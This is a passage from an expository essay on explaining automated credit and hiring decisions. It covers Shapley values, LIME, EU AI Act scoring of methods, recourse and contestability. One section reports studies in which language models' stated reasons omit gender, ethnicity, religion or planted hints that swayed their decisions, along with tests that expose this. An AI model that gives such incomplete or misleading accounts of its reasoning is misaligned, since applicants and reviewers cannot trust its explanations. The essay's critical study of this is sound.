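Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not include i. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's output for an artificial applicant who has the real applicant's values for the inputs in S and the reference's values for the rest. The last bracket is the change in output from switching input i when only the inputs in S have already switched. The factor in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S switch before i. For example, if i is the missed payment and S contains only the debt share, the factor is 1! × 2! / 4!, or 2 in 24, because two of the 24 orders begin with the debt share followed by the missed payment.

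Each input has its own fixed weight in z, so switching it changes z by the same amount in all 24 orders, and the Shapley values are the shares in the table. The order matters for the probability. Switching the missed payment first, starting from the average applicant, lowers the probability from 85% to 75%, while switching it last lowers it from 60% to 45%. The average drop over all orders is about 13 percentage points for the missed payment, 13 for the debts, 8 for the address and 6 for income.

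The bank could also divide the decision itself among the inputs, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. When she is compared with the average applicant, each of the four inputs gets exactly a quarter of the refusal, because the model would still approve an applicant with any three of her values and the average for the fourth. When she is compared with the recent mover, the missed payment gets 92%. Anyone who asks for "the Shapley values" of a decision therefore needs to know which output the lender divided and which reference it used.

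Shapley's rule is appealing for its mathematical properties. The shares always add up to the difference between the two outputs, an input that never affects the output gets zero, and two inputs with identical effects get equal shares. When two models are added together, each input's share is the sum of its shares in the separate models. Shapley's rule is the only one that meets all four conditions, but they do not determine who the reference should be.

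The calculation grows quickly with the number of inputs. Four inputs produce 16 artificial applicants and 30 produce more than a billion, so software for complex models often uses shortcuts. SHAP, a widely used family of methods based on Shapley values, includes exact and approximate versions. The approximate ones can be less faithful, meaning they report less accurately what produced the output, as Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul note in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026). "XAI" stands for explainable AI, and "model-agnostic" methods work with any type of model because they need only its inputs and outputs.

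### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", doesn't need a reference applicant. It describes how the model behaves near one person's file:

1. Generate a large number of slightly altered copies of the file.
2. Run the model on each copy and record the output.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to these results.
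5. Report the weights of the simple model as the explanation.

For the loan applicant's probability of repaying, the simple model would have slopes of about a quarter of the original weights. In this model, one missed payment would lower her probability by 20 percentage points, and spending an extra tenth of her income on debts would lower it by 10. This is a good approximation for files close to hers, and it correctly predicts the 65% she would get without the missed payment. But it would be wrong for someone with a z of 3, whose probability would fall by only about 2 points with the same extra debt.

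LIME is less reliable when the score jumps suddenly. Suppose the model subtracted nothing for debts up to 40% of income and 1.8 for any debts above that. Her z would still be −0.2. If all the altered copies had debt shares between 43% and 47%, LIME would show that debts made no difference, although getting below 40% would easily win her the loan. If the copies ranged from 30% to 60%, it would show a strong effect. Whoever runs LIME chooses how widely the copies vary, and there is no generally correct choice.

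The copies are also random, so two runs on the same file can give different explanations. An applicant who asked twice might get two different sets of reasons from an unchanged model, unless the lender stored the first answer. Because of this, Sovrano and colleagues gave LIME the lowest possible rating for stability.

### Why the methods disagree

LIME and Shapley values can rank the same inputs in opposite orders even when both are calculated correctly. Ranking LIME's weights requires a common scale, because a weight per thousand euros can't be compared with a weight per missed payment. One option is to multiply each weight by how much applicants typically differ on that input. Suppose the typical differences are 1,500 euros of income, ten percentage points of debt share, half a missed payment and six years at an address. For z, LIME would then give income 0.90, address 0.60, and debts and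 missed payments 0.40 each, which is the reverse of the Shapley ranking against the average applicant.

The rankings differ because LIME measures how sensitive the score is to each input, while Shapley values measure how much each input contributed to the gap between the applicant's score and the reference. Income has a strong effect in this model, but hers is not far below average. The Shapley ranking suits a refusal notice better because she wants to know what counted against her. Sensitivity alone doesn't show that, since a millionaire's score could be just as sensitive to income.

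With complex models, there is a less innocent source of disagreement. One of the methods may simply have approximated the model badly, and the lender can't tell this from the two lists. It can test particular statements, though. If an explanation puts the missed payment first, the lender can delete the missed payment from the file and run the original model again. If the score hardly moves, the explanation needs a closer look. (The effect could still be real if another input, such as a second bad mark on the file, has the same effect on its own.)

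### Inputs that depend on each other

The loan model has another problem, unrelated to approximation. Income affects the score twice, because the debt share is a fraction of income. If the applicant earned 3,000 euros and still paid 1,125 a month on her debts, her debt share would fall to 37.5%. Her z would rise by 0.30 because of the higher income and by another 0.30 because of the lower debt share, and the bank would approve the loan. Income's share in the table is only −0.30, half of the amount by which the missing 500 euros lowered her score.

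Suppose the bank describes the same model with monthly payments as the input instead of the debt share. The average applicant earns 3,000 euros and spends 30% of it, or 900 euros, on debts. Income and payments now interact, so the order matters, and averaging gives:

| Input | Share with "debt share" as the input | Share with "debt payments" as the input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | −0.30 | −0.57 |
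| Debts | −0.60 | −0.33 |
| Missed payments | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Years at address | −0.40 | −0.40 |

Every applicant gets the same score under both descriptions, but low income has risen from the weakest reason to almost the strongest, and debts have dropped from joint first to last. Whoever defined the features probably didn't think about refusal letters.

In most data, the links between inputs are statistical rather than arithmetical. For example, older people tend to have longer credit histories. This is a problem for Shapley values because calculating them involves combining two people's values, and the result may describe someone who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of borrowing. The provider had no such borrowers in its records, so the model's output for them is little more than a guess, but it is still included in the average.

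One way around this is to fill in the unswitched inputs with values typical of people who resemble the applicant on the switched ones. That avoids impossible people, but it can give a share to an input that the model never uses. If the bank held her postcode but left it out of the model, the postcode could still get a share because it helps to predict her income. This may be useful to someone looking for hidden discrimination, but it would be wrong in a letter to the applicant, because EU law requires the bank to explain what it actually applied to her data.

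### Explanations that hide an input

A lender that uses a forbidden input, such as sex, has a reason to want a misleading explanation, and it can get one through its choice of reference. If the reference for each woman is another woman, sex gets a share of zero in every letter, however much it lowers women's scores. Shapley values and LIME also both test the model on artificial applicants, so a lender can build a model that scores them fairly but discriminates against real people.

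BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, discusses these methods in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), written for people working on the AI Act. It considers them useful for research and for improving models, but finds their secure and reliable use in official assessments and consumer protection "questionable". The two uses differ because a developer looking for faults in their own model wants the explanation to be right, while a company under investigation may not. An authority should therefore choose the reference itself, test the model on real files and compare results for men and women directly, without relying on the lender's explanations.

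### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues tried to measure which methods best suit the explanations that the AI Act requires. They began with 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods and kept ten that appeared in at least ten of the surveys. They rated each from 1 to 5 on seven properties in three groups:

- **Faithfulness:** whether the explanation leaves out inputs that had no influence, includes those that did, and covers the model's full reasoning.
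- **Robustness:** whether similar cases get similar explanations, and how well the method resists manipulation.
- **Complexity:** whether the explanation is short, and how much detail it gives.

A legal expert among the three then worked out which properties each part of the Act requires. For Article 86, which gives affected people a right to an explanation, the explanation must include the influential inputs and no others, be stable and be short. Resistance to manipulation counts half as much as stability, and full coverage and fine detail don't count. A method's overall score is the average of its results in the three groups.

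These are the scores for Article 86, calculated from the ratings with the study's formula:

| Method | What it produces | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | Shares for each input | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | A short if-then rule that fixes the result | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | Rules selected with the help of SHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
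| CEM | Smallest facts whose presence or absence matters | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | Several small changes that reverse the result | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| ICE | A curve for each input in one case | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| RuleFit | A weighted list of rules | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Decision tree | A simplified copy of the model | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| LIME | Weights of a local approximation | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

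The tenth method, PDP, averages over all cases, so it can't explain an individual decision and gets no score here. It does get a score for the technical documentation that providers must write, but Anchors, CEM, DiCE and LIME don't, because they explain only single cases. SHAP again scores highest for documentation, with 0.76, followed by RuleSHAP with 0.73.

SHAP's first place under Article 86 looks fairly secure, since it would still lead if both of its faithfulness ratings fell from 5 to 4. The order below it is much less certain. If Anchors had received a 2 instead of a 3 for including all influential inputs, it would have dropped from second place to fifth. Sovrano and colleagues varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found the same ranking, but they did not vary the ratings, which involve most of the judgement. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and the three researchers changed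 every one after checking the literature.

A bank should be careful about what it concludes from SHAP's score, because none of the seven properties covers the choice of reference. The two columns of reasons in the loan table give the applicant different main reasons, yet both are exact Shapley values and would earn full marks for faithfulness. The legal criteria are also specific to the Act. In its draft on the GDPR, the Dutch authority asks for the weighting of factors and the intermediate steps, which would make full coverage and detail matter again. Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that a high score does not prove legal compliance.

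### Using only models that people can read

The study left out models that need no separate explanation, which Górski calls interpretable. His example is logistic regression, because someone with the right training can follow the formula from the inputs to the result. He notes that banks often favour simple models because their staff can work with them easily.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue more generally against explaining opaque models after the fact. Such explanations often come from a second, simpler model. If the simpler model matched the original completely, the original would no longer be opaque and there would be nothing left to explain. Otherwise, the simpler model's explanations are unfaithful, or nobody knows how faithful they are.

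This argument is strong against LIME and against decision trees that imitate a complex model, but weaker against methods that query the original model directly. For example, a bank can remove the missed payment from the applicant's file, run the original model again and report that it would have approved the loan. That statement is exactly true however complex the model is, although it covers only one change. Exact Shapley values also use the original model rather than a simplified copy.

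Afroogh and colleagues write mainly about deep neural networks and language models, and they accept that explanation tools help developers find faults. They also cite Hoffman's analysis of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021, most of which gave users only shallow explanations. They propose readable models and programmes in which experts verify a system's results as alternatives. The bank would learn from verification how often the model is right, but it would not discover a stranger's missed payment on the applicant's file.

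Opaque models often perform extremely well, as Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge, and their defenders usually argue that they predict better than simpler models. But much of their success comes from images and language, where a single pixel or word means little on its own and the model has to find the useful patterns itself. In a loan file, people have already recorded useful information such as income and missed payments, so a simple formula has a better chance of predicting well. Some models fall between the two. An additive model, for example, can use a curve instead of a fixed weight for each input, so that a fifth missed payment lowers the score less than the first, and the bank can still print every curve.

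Better predictions matter to applicants. If an opaque model got one more decision in 100 right, a bank with 10,000 applicants would make 100 fewer mistakes. Some of the avoided mistakes would be refusals of people who would have repaid, and those people would surely rather have the loan than a clearer refusal letter. If a readable model is less accurate, it needs another benefit to make up for that, such as making it easier for staff and applicants to notice wrong records and unreasonable rules.

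A readable model doesn't solve everything, since the loan applicant's conflicting lists of reasons all came from a model with four inputs and a published formula. But it does let her, or someone helping her, see the weights and repeat the calculation with a different reference. With an opaque model, she would have to trust the bank's choice of reference.

To estimate how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model, a bank can fit both kinds of model to the same old loans and compare their predictions on newer ones. The comparison will be incomplete because the bank doesn't know whether the people its previous model refused would have repaid. A better model or a better explanation would have made the most difference to those people.

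## Whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

Somebody has to work out the reasons for a scoring model's decision, whereas a language model can write a paragraph of reasons along with the decision. Most applicants would find that paragraph easier to read than a column of Shapley values, but they couldn't tell from it whether the stated reasons led to the decision. In draft guidance, the Dutch data protection authority rejects asking a language model to explain itself, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 help show how much of that caution is justified.

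### Where language models come in

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes recruitment tools that use language models to extract skills and job histories from CVs and to assess candidates against qualifications that a recruiter has approved. A model can also rank the candidates, summarise a case file, recommend an outcome or draft the refusal letter. A person usually stays involved. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they rejected nobody without human review. But if the reviewer reads the model's reasons instead of the whole file, the quality of the review depends heavily on whether those reasons are true.

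Even when a decision has already been made and a model only drafts the letter explaining it, the letter can mislead the applicant. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) had 20 models explain refusals under seven sets of rules, including those for US food aid, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home, either of which barred it from public housing. The model correctly gave the assets as a reason but didn't mention the home, so the family could have reduced its assets, reapplied and been refused again. Where several rules could each block a request, 37% of the explanations that gave at least one reason in full had this defect, though the most capable models mostly avoided it.

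Models also make mistakes when they put computed reasons into words. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), the two smallest models correctly stated whether a factor had helped or hurt the person only 71–76% of the time. In the German credit data, for example, having no checking account counted in some applicants' favour, but smaller models tended to write the opposite because it sounded more plausible. A bank can catch such errors by comparing the letter with the calculation, but not if the language model made the decision itself, because then there is no separate calculation.

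### Why a rationale can differ from the cause

Suppose the bank gives the loan applicant's file to a language model, the model answers "refuse", and the bank asks it why. The model generates text that is likely to follow the file and its own answer. An explanation that her debts are 45% of her income would be equally plausible if the missed payment or her surname had caused the refusal. In the scoring model, by contrast, the 0.8 for a missed payment is part of the calculation that led to her refusal.

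Many systems write out their reasoning before the answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text can influence the answer, because the model continues from what it has already written. But a person's surname could also have influenced the reasoning, by making the same debts look worse.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two faults in models' explanations. An incomplete explanation leaves out something that influenced the answer, and an unsound one cites something that didn't. The paper illustrates the first with an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations discussed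 skills and age but never gender.

### Changing only the name

The nurse example contains the main test of faithfulness. An employer could apply it to a CV-screening model as follows:

1. Collect a large number of CVs and make two copies of each, identical except that one is from Daniel and the other from Daniela.
2. Give every copy to the model in a separate conversation and ask for a decision with reasons.
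3. Count the CVs for which only Daniela gets an interview, and those for which only Daniel does.
4. Check whether the reasons in those pairs cite the name or gender as a factor.

Suppose that out of 1,000 CVs, 45 get an interview only under the name Daniela and 15 only under the name Daniel. The model favours Daniela by 3 percentage points. A language model can answer the same request differently on different runs, so a single flipped pair proves very little, and some of these 60 decisions probably flipped by chance. But chance should flip about as many in each direction. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired decisions, divides the squared difference between the two counts by their sum: (45 − 15)² / 60 = 15. A result above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. A split of 32 to 28 would give 0.27, which is no evidence of an effect.

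If the reasons mention gender in six of the 60 pairs, the model is mostly leaving out something that affected its decisions. The six should be compared with the number of pairs that gender explains, not with all 60. If chance flipped 15 decisions each way, gender explains only the other 30, so even a perfectly faithful model would mention it in about half of the pairs.

The test also needs to include an input that should affect the decision. If deleting a required qualification never changes the decision, a rejection letter that cites a missing qualification is hard to believe.

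### Results in hiring and lending

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this test and ran it on seven models, using 1,336 hiring cases, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. One language model suggested factors that might matter, and others wrote the paired versions and checked the reasons. A factor counted as unmentioned if it appeared in the reasons for no more than 30% of flipped decisions.

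The researchers found that gender or ethnicity affected the decisions of all seven models without appearing in their stated reasons. The effects were mostly between 2 and 6 percentage points and favoured women and minority applicants. In one loan example, Claude Sonnet 4 received two applications that differed only in a sentence about religion. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one application but as outweighed by good credit in the other. Overall, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

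That 12.4% is weaker evidence against Claude than it looks. The published effect size and p-value imply roughly 350 flipped decisions, with only about 90 more in one direction than the other. If chance caused the rest, a fully faithful model would have cited religion in about a quarter of the flipped decisions. Claude's rate was well below that, but a 30% threshold would have flagged even the faithful model. However, the test is lenient in another respect, because it counts dismissing a factor as mentioning it. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted applicants' ethnicity and then called it irrelevant to lending, when it could still have affected the decision.

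*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found larger gaps. With simple prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, the models treated matched CVs almost equally, so an employer who tested only those prompts would have concluded that the models were fair. Adding a real company's description of its culture, or telling the model to accept only the top 10%, produced differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, again in favour of Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks also read Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning on 63 CVs where the demographic signal had flipped the decision, and none of it acknowledged race or gender.

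The direction of the bias also depends on the task. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, and all five estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1–2.8% on average. The versions differed in descriptive wording as well as names and pronouns, and the wording explained part of the gap. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall effect of caste-associated surnames in four other models. An employer therefore has to test its own model, with its own prompt, on the decision it makes, rather than rely on another employer's results.

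### Removing the reasons a model gives

Medical studies have mostly looked for unsound explanations by deleting what the model cited and checking whether its answer changed. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model named five clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) removed individual reasoning steps in tests with GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the answer changed about 10% of the time.

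These figures probably exaggerate the problem. As with the loan file, removing a real reason may not change the answer if the remaining reasons, such as other symptoms of the same disease, are enough to support it. This may also explain why removals changed wrong answers more often than right ones, which Bolla and colleagues call a paradox. Easy questions tend to contain several good clues. A model that is unsure may also change its answer on the second run whatever the researchers remove.

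In a second experiment, which is harder to explain away, Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74–85% of the time, although they had answered about 90% of the questions correctly without the added line. Claude acknowledged the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models almost never did. A note in a benefits file from a colleague who suspects fraud could sway a model's recommendation in the same way, and the caseworker reading the model's reasons would not know.

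### The case for listening to the model

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests miss what explanations do well. A faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will decide in a similar case. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, including patients who might have heart disease and employees who might resign. Other models predicted the second decision, with and without the explanation of the first. They made 11–37% fewer errors with the explanation.

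So the explanations contain information, but much of it doesn't seem to come from the model's knowledge of itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the benefit was only 2–4 percentage points smaller. For Claude models, it fell from 30% to 28%. In addition, 5–15% of explanations misled all five predictors.

These results are consistent with the hiring studies. An explanation can be right that debts matter a great deal and still omit a 3-point preference for one religion. Such an explanation is good enough for a developer looking for ideas about how a model behaves, but an applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know about the omitted preference. The Dutch authority is therefore right not to accept the model's own account as sufficient.

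### What gives better evidence

Running the model several times takes little effort and shows whether its reasons are stable. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against relying on a single run, since even removing a comma can change the output. When Bolla and colleagues asked each question ten times, the models gave the same answer in 73–96% of runs, but their lists of key factors overlapped by only 3–14%, perhaps partly because the models worded the same idea differently. Stable reasons are still weak evidence that the model is giving its real ones, because it can consistently leave out a factor that influenced its answer, such as gender.

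Changing the input in controlled ways is the best-tested method of checking a model's stated reasons, and Luo and colleagues have turned it into a remedy. A second model deletes every fact that the explanation doesn't give as a reason, and the first model decides again without those facts. If the reasons for rejecting Daniela mention only her skills, the second model removes her name before the final decision. On quiz questions with a planted hint, the correlation between what influenced the answer and what the explanation gave as a reason rose from about 0.3 to about 0.9 in two small models. Bias is harder to remove from a CV, because details other than the name can reveal a candidate's background. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured candidates who belonged to the alumni network of a historically Black college, even with the names removed, and *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan,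 Khoo and colleagues, 2026) also reports bias from subtle cultural markers in anonymised CVs.

Asking the model what would have changed its decision works less well. According to *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), the changes models suggest usually reverse the decision but are far larger than necessary. A borrower who was refused a loan might be told she needs twice her income when a small reduction in debt would be enough.

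If a model says that a fact is missing from a text, a reader can check whether it is. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested small models on encyclopedia questions and found that in about 32% of specific rejections, the text contained the fact the model called missing. In some experiments but not others, adding facts that were missing changed the model's choice more than adding an irrelevant sentence did.

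Logs of the documents a model retrieved show what it had available, but not what it used. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) examined models that help sort suspected money-laundering cases. With retrieved sources alone, the system scored 0.57 on a test of whether its output responded properly when evidence was removed. Adding checks that altered the case and compared the decisions raised the score to 0.76.

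An employer can also have the model mark each required qualification as present, absent or unclear, then apply a fixed rule to the marks instead of asking the model for an overall verdict. A recruiter can check every mark against the CV without knowing how the model arrived at it. This check is necessary because when Roy and colleagues removed required qualifications from invented CVs, the four models detected the omission between 26% and 87% of the time. Direct comparisons have a different weakness. All four models chose the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second, and an explanation that discussed only the candidates' skills would not reveal that the order had affected the choice.

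The most direct evidence comes from inside the model. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Karvonen and Marks averaged them over texts about people of different races and genders, and used the differences to locate where the model represented each attribute. They then moved those activations to a neutral midpoint while the model read a CV. The interview gaps shrank to less than 2.5 percentage points, and usually to less than 1, which is strong evidence that these representations had influenced the decisions. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method requires access to the model's internals, which most customers of commercial models don't have, and someone must first suspect that a particular attribute is affecting the decisions. The method is still untried in medicine, where *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical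 reasoning in large language models* (2026) found no clinical study comparing stated reasoning with internal representations.

### Human officials also rationalise

Defenders of these systems can reply that people give false reasons too. A recruiter put off by a name is unlikely to write that in the file, and may not realise it. Plenty of evidence shows that names affect human decisions. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries that found widespread ethnic discrimination in hiring. In another experiment, with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names reduced the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. These studies recorded what employers did rather than how they explained it, so they can't show whether people or models give more faithful reasons.

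The reply rebuts the argument that the work should go back to people just because a model's explanations are incomplete. It does not excuse false explanations, because neither Regulation B nor the CJEU's judgment allows them.

It also doesn't excuse an employer who hasn't tested its model. A recruiter would notice if the same CV arrived twice under different names, but an employer can give a model 1,000 such pairs, with each CV in a separate conversation, before using it on any applicant. The employer has more reason to test, too, because one model may screen far more people than any recruiter could.

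The employer also cannot assume that a human reviewer will correct the model. University of Washington researchers had 528 people choose among job candidates using AI recommendations, and most went along with the AI's bias unless it was obvious. A reviewer who does this may then write sincere reasons of her own for a preference that came from the model.

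## Explanations for changing a future result and for contesting a past one

Recourse is what the loan applicant can do to get a better decision next time, such as changing something about her finances before she applies again. Contestability is her ability to show that the bank was wrong to refuse her and should reverse its decision. Researchers have proposed counterfactual explanations for both purposes. These tell people what would have had to be different for them to get a different decision.

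The bank's letter contained two counterfactuals, one about her debt payments and one about the missed payment. The first is useful advice but gives her no grounds for complaint, since she does pay 1,125 euros a month. She can't undo a missed payment, so the second doesn't help her as advice, but it is her best argument for a complaint if the payment was never hers.

### Finding the smallest change

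König, who has worked on both problems, and several colleagues set out the usual definition of the search. As König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, put it, a computer looks for the altered file x′ that is cheapest to reach from the real file x, provided that the model approves it:

choose x′ to minimise cost(x, x′), subject to decision(x′) = approve

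For the loan applicant, z has to rise from −0.2 to just above zero. If only one input may change, these are the smallest changes that would be enough:

| Input | Change needed | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly income | 334 euros more, with the same debt share | She needs a raise |
| Debt share of income | Just under 40% instead of 45% | She has to cut her payments by more than 125 euros a month |
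| Missed payments | None instead of one | She can't change the past |
| Years at address | Just over four instead of two | She has to wait |

Whether 334 euros is a smaller change than two years depends on the cost function, which somebody has to choose. A common approach is to divide each change by how much applicants typically differ on that input. With the typical differences used earlier for LIME, the raise is the smallest single change, at 0.22 of a typical difference, followed by the address at 0.33 and the debt share at 0.5. This measure doesn't account for how hard it is for her to get a raise.

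The search can also produce an impossible file. If it can change all four inputs at once and measures straight-line distance, the nearest approved file has 181 euros more income, a debt share of 44.5%, an extra half a year at the address and 0.97 missed payments.

### Limits on what can change

To avoid such results, the search needs rules about which changes are possible. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) gives examples from lending. Nobody can change their age at will, and a count of late payments has to be a whole number. Some inputs also change together, so a borrower can't add three years to her credit history without getting three years older.

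Under these rules, some people have no recourse. Cheon and colleagues fitted three types of model to three public lending datasets and checked every change that the rules allowed. Depending on the dataset and the model, between 0.2% and 53.1% of refused applicants could do nothing to get approved. The researchers also give a simple invented example of how this can happen, in which the most accurate model refuses everyone aged 60 or over, whatever their savings.

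They then tested the lists of up to four reasons that American lenders send. For a logistic regression on home-equity loans, 77.3% of the lists made with SHAP contained no input that could have reversed the refusal on its own. This figure overstates SHAP's failures, because 59% of these applicants had no such input. They either had to change several inputs together or had no recourse. Among the remaining 41%, SHAP listed at least one useful input for just over half, and LIME for fewer than one in five. A lender that wants to advise applicants therefore needs to search separately for changes that would reverse the refusal.

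An explanation that names the right input can still mislead people if it leaves out how much the input must change and in which direction. In another of the study's models, a borrower who was using 99% of her available credit would have got a loan at 66% but not at 55%. An applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 could succeed only by earning at least 581 less. Instead of sending that advice, the lender should treat such a result as a sign of a fault in the model and investigate before refusing anyone else.

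For people who can't change a future result, Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the explanation and notifying developers or regulators. An American lender couldn't withhold the explanation, since Regulation B still requires it to give reasons. Withholding it would also be a mistake, because these people may have the most to gain from contesting the decision. The lender could instead give the reasons and add that no change by the applicant would have helped.

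### Side effects and separate rules

The figure of 334 euros in the table assumes that the applicant's debt share stays at 45% as her income rises, which would mean paying 150 euros a month more towards her debts. If her payments stay at 1,125 euros, a raise also lowers her debt share, and 157 euros is enough. A bank that told her she needed 334 euros would be giving her more than twice the correct figure.

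Causal recourse deals with this by searching over actions instead of altered files. A causal model predicts how each action would affect the other inputs, and the search finds the easiest action that is likely enough to lead to approval. In the loan example, the side effect can be calculated with simple arithmetic. In most real cases, the lender would need a reliable model of how, for example, a new job affects savings, and it rarely has one.

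In a score, a high income can make up for heavy debts, but separate benefit rules allow no such trade-off, as in the public housing case described earlier. In six of the seven rule systems that Arunkumar examined, at least 95% of the refusals with several reasons would have stood even if the person had fixed any one correct reason. Asking language models directly what the person should change did not solve this. Following the advice of three of the smaller models exactly as written won approval only 17–21% of the time. Asking the models for every rule that blocked the request worked better. The agency can also check any advice before sending it by making the suggested change in the file and running the rules again.

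### Advice that expires

People need time to pay off a debt or finish a degree, and by then the lender or employer may have retrained its model. König and colleagues cite earlier work showing that advice can fail even if the new model is fitted to the same data. Their own study concerns how the advice itself changes the data, which is a less obvious cause of failure.

They give the example of a company that screens applicants for software jobs. Its model has learned that good programmers tend to have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The company could advise rejected applicants to get a degree or to become more active on GitHub. A degree teaches people to program, but GitHub activity is only a sign of skill, and free tools can fake it by posting something every day. If enough applicants do this, the next model learns to ignore GitHub, and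 people who followed the advice about GitHub get rejected again.

The researchers therefore distinguish improvement, which makes a person better qualified, from gaming, which raises only the score. They simulated what happens when rejected applicants follow their advice and the model is then refitted with their data included. In the simulation based on college grades, the acceptance rate of people who had followed advice from ordinary counterfactuals or causal recourse dropped by nearly 80% after the update. When advice was restricted to real improvements, the acceptance rate held in every setting. The researchers had deliberately made gaming easier than improvement, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about actual lenders.

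Improvement does not guarantee acceptance either. In one of their examples, a model rejects people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity, and these people tend to be less able to work independently. If they all get degrees, only about one in five becomes qualified for the job, so a degree becomes a weaker sign of ability. An updated model could then reject everyone with a degree, including those who became qualified by getting one.

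In the loan example, paying off debt is mostly improvement, since it leaves the applicant more money to repay the new loan. Staying at the same address probably isn't improvement. If the bank advertised that four years at an address helps, some people would keep their parents' address on file, and address history would soon become a weaker predictor of repayment.

Ceccon and Radanović (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, present a method for choosing advice intended to stay valid for a set period while other applicants also adapt. This matters most where places are limited, because a candidate can improve and still lose to others who improved more. A simpler option is for the bank to promise to approve the applicant if she gets her payments below 1,000 euros within a year and nothing else in her file gets worse. The bank would then carry the risk of changing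 its model.

### Four levels of contestability

All this advice assumes the refusal was right. If the missed payment was a stranger's, telling the applicant to cut her debts makes her compensate for the credit bureau's mistake.

To say when she should win a dispute, one needs a definition of a wrong decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, use the decision maker's own standards. They compare three decisions, where 1 means approval and τ is the threshold, which is 0.5 for the bank:

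- **With knowledge of the future:** d\* = 1 if she will repay, and 0 if she won't.
- **With the true probability:** d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, where x is her correct data and p(x) is the actual share of people with that data who repay.
- **In reality:** d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, where x̃ is the data on file and p̂ is the model's estimate.

The refusal is "normatively contestable" if it differs from the first decision and "epistemically contestable" if it differs from the second. If the model's 45% is exactly right, the bank is epistemically correct to refuse everyone with her inputs, because it lends only above 50%. But 45% of those refusals are normatively wrong, and nobody can tell at the time which ones.

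The other two levels are about people with similar files. A decision is "somewhere contestable" if the model decides wrongly for at least one such file, and the model is "somewhere inaccurate" if it gives a wrong probability for at least one.

| Level | What is wrong | What can show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normative contestability | The bank refused someone who would have repaid | A fact that the model did not consider |
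| Epistemic contestability | Her correct data and the true probability support approval | A wrong record, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly for a similar file | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a correct intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model gives a similar file the wrong probability | A LIME weight that conflicts with a correct intuition |

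Freiesleben and colleagues chose the bank's own standards because most disputes are negotiated and never reach a court. A bank can't easily reject an argument based on its own aim of lending to people who will repay. But because the standards are the bank's own, the applicant can't use these definitions to argue that a 50% threshold is too strict, or that the bank shouldn't consider how long she has lived at an address.

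### Why the usual explanations prove so little

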